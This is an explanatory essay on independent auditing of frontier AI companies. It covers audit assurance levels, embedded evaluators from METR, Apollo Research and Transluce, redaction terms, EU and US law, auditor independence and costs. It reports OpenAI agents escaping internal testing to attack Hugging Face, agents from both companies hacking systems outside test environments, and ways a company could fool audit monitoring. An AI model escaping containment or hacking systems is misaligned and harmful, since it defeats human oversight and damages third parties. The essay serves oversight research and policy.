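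An auditor can look for a training run missing from the company's records by comparing the recorded work with what the company's chips could have done. If the chips could have done 100 units of computing in a year and the recorded work adds up to 88, the company has to explain the other 12. Idle chips and failed jobs may account for some of the gap, so the auditor needs reliable logs of what each chip did. AAL-3 requires such logs, along with cryptographic evidence of where the records came from.

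A company could defeat an AAL-3 audit by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others. AAL-4 auditors would therefore attack their own monitoring to find its weaknesses, destructively test hardware samples and offer rewards to people who reveal hidden computing. These auditors could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

Brundage and colleagues judged in January that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, for both organisational and technical reasons. An AAL-3 audit would need better tools for tracking computing, several accredited auditors on long contracts, funding from someone other than the company, and an oversight body with the power to inspect the audit. They call for an accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors, neither of which the industry had.

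### Why audit the whole company?

An accurate test of one system can still give a false picture of the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's public chatbot handles 90 million conversations a month and helps a scammer in one of every 1,000. An auditor measures that rate correctly, but the company also sells businesses a version with weaker filters, which handles 10 million conversations a month and helps a scammer in one of every 20. The chatbot produces 90,000 harmful conversations a month and the business version produces 500,000. The rate across the company is 0.59 per cent, almost six times the 0.1 per cent the auditor measured.

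Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe other ways it can arise. A company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when it works as an agent and receives the task in small steps. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights on poorly defended servers, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

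The Hugging Face attack, by OpenAI agents that had escaped during internal testing, shows that danger can arise outside the released product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the problem. Outside evaluators often worked this way until recently. Apollo Research is an evaluator and benefits from wider access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument. Much also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

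An auditor of the whole company would examine its models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a step towards this, a pilot study that assessed companies for only one kind of risk, the risk from agents that they use themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the study, including the models' unedited reasoning.

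### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic had compared this to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

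Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under these terms. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR assignment though published five days after the announcement, had considerably different terms. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

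In November, METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the categories announced in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

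The assessment still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

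The public statement was literally consistent with the private estimate, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. This is good evidence that access to internal documents can reveal selective wording, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement would expose fraud, because Anthropic gave METR the private version and a company that wanted to deceive its auditor could have withheld it.

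METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company in that it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. All four work within scopes agreed with the company. Some of the terms are better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything.

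Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally vouches for the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for it, Apollo Research can say so.

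METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings to help OpenAI, mainly its researchers, monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will publish a list of its access requests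 and OpenAI's decisions on them.

OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. A delay is sensible when a report would show attackers a security hole. But if it runs past a product's launch, customers will have to decide whether to use the product without knowing about the problem.

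The levels in the following table are a judgement based on the published terms, not ratings by the companies or the assessors.

| Arrangement | Scope | The company's control over publication | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; can require redactions | AAL-2, with some of the access expected at AAL-3 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would detect them | Can request redactions and delays; employees' statements need its backing or independent proof | AAL-2, for a few claims |
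| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run | Can request redactions and delays | AAL-2, for one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected internal tests | Can request redactions and delays; no results on internal-only models | AAL-1, with some of the documents expected at AAL-2 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Can request redactions and delays | None; closer to consultancy |

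None of these arrangements could rule out deception. Six people can't independently account for all of a large company's computing, and the published terms don't give assessors the unannounced inspections or tamper-evident records that AAL-4 requires. The terms also restrict whom assessors can talk to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors at Apollo Research, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who knew about a fraud probably wouldn't want to report it that way.

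Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the embedded assessments at OpenAI were very narrow in scope and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

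### What does the law compel?

All of this access is voluntary. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company that breaks its pledge may suffer only damage to its reputation. Under European law, by contrast, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

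Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. A company can therefore be fined for deceiving its examiner even if nobody proves that its model is dangerous.

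The penalty could deter some frauds that an audit can't rule out. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €400 million by hiding a fault, and the Commission would fine it the maximum €600 million if it found out. Under the earlier cost model, ignoring the small cost of the deception, the fraud stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 40 per cent (400/(400 + 600)). If the company expects a fine of only €100 million, the chance would have to reach 80 per cent.

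The Commission may soon use its new powers. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest inside the company before a model's release, where the Hugging Face attack began.

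American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law, as signed, requires an independent audit of the whole company.

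The laws also cover different risks. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act fully covers the first three and partly covers social harms.

Enforcing California's ban on false statements requires someone to discover that a statement is false. An auditor with access to private records could do this. A regulator that only reads what companies publish would usually need a whistleblower or an incident to reveal it.

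### Secrets and costs

Anyone with deep access could leak a secret or be hacked. At least two leading AI companies have already had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. They propose that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could also summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly, though auditors would then depend on the accuracy of the summaries.

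Such measures protect secrets from careless auditors, but they don't help the public judge the auditors' conclusions. The redacted METR assessment shows how much information redaction can keep from readers. Giving the full report to someone else who can act on it partly solves this problem. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive full reports too. A regulator would be the better safeguard if senior people at the company were part of the deception.

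Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low for companies that produce huge numbers of records. METR's use of AI to read the records of a single incident, the Hugging Face attack, cost roughly $400,000.

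Several million dollars would be a small expense for the largest developers but could be a heavy burden for a smaller company, which is one reason to match the level to the risk. The paper recommends AAL-2 for the leading developers and AAL-1 for frontier developers in general, meaning those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. A shortage of skilled auditors may be harder to fix than a shortage of money, because the people who understand these systems best often work for the companies that build them.

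### Can the auditor be independent?

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid offending it. OpenAI offered to pay all of its outside assessors under its 2025 terms, though it said payment never depended on the results. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, but OpenAI is providing the computing, equipment and workspace. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

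Auditors can also depend on a company in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

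METR's published record is a partial answer. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic still gave it more access before its November review, which said the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. But these disagreements were about how to interpret evidence. They don't show what would happen if an evaluator accused Anthropic of fraud, including whether the evaluator would keep its access.

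Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Six of the paper's authors are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the organisations that would carry out these audits helped write the proposed standard. This is another reason for an outside body to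 set the final rules.

A legal right of access would solve part of the problem, because a company can't end the European Commission's oversight the way Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. The Commission would still need enough technical staff, or independent experts of its own, to use what it obtained.

### Could an audit make matters worse?

Gyges goes further and argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. An audit could make people too trusting if they mistake a limited check for a thorough one. Suppose 10 of 100 companies are hiding something serious, and an audit passes every honest company but catches only 5 per cent of the dishonest ones. On average, 99.5 companies would pass, and 9.5 of them would be dishonest. Passing the audit would therefore lower the chance that a company is dishonest only from 10 per cent to about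 9.5 per cent. If the audit caught 90 per cent of the dishonest companies, that chance would fall to about 1.1 per cent.

Someone who sees only the word "passed" can't tell these audits apart. The assurance levels are meant to prevent this by making auditors state how deeply they looked and what they assumed. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when a company changes something important. Apollo Research's right to publicly explain the limits of its work at OpenAI serves the same purpose. But labels only help people who read them, and a company has little reason to mention in its marketing that AAL-1 auditors largely relied on what it told them.

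Transparency and liability are the main alternatives to an audit. Publishing more information lets anyone look for faults, costs less and doesn't depend on one auditor's judgement. But the company writes the reports, and Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell whether it has softened or withheld bad results. Some important details also have to stay secret. The difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates became known because someone outside the company had read both.

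Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so nobody has to inspect the company in advance. Liability works best when victims can prove who harmed them. A successful deception makes that harder, and the threat of a lawsuit can give a company another reason to hide its records. Damages also come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and they may exceed what the company can pay. Liability would still complement an audit. Tamper-evident records could serve as evidence in court, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to demand a thorough inspection.
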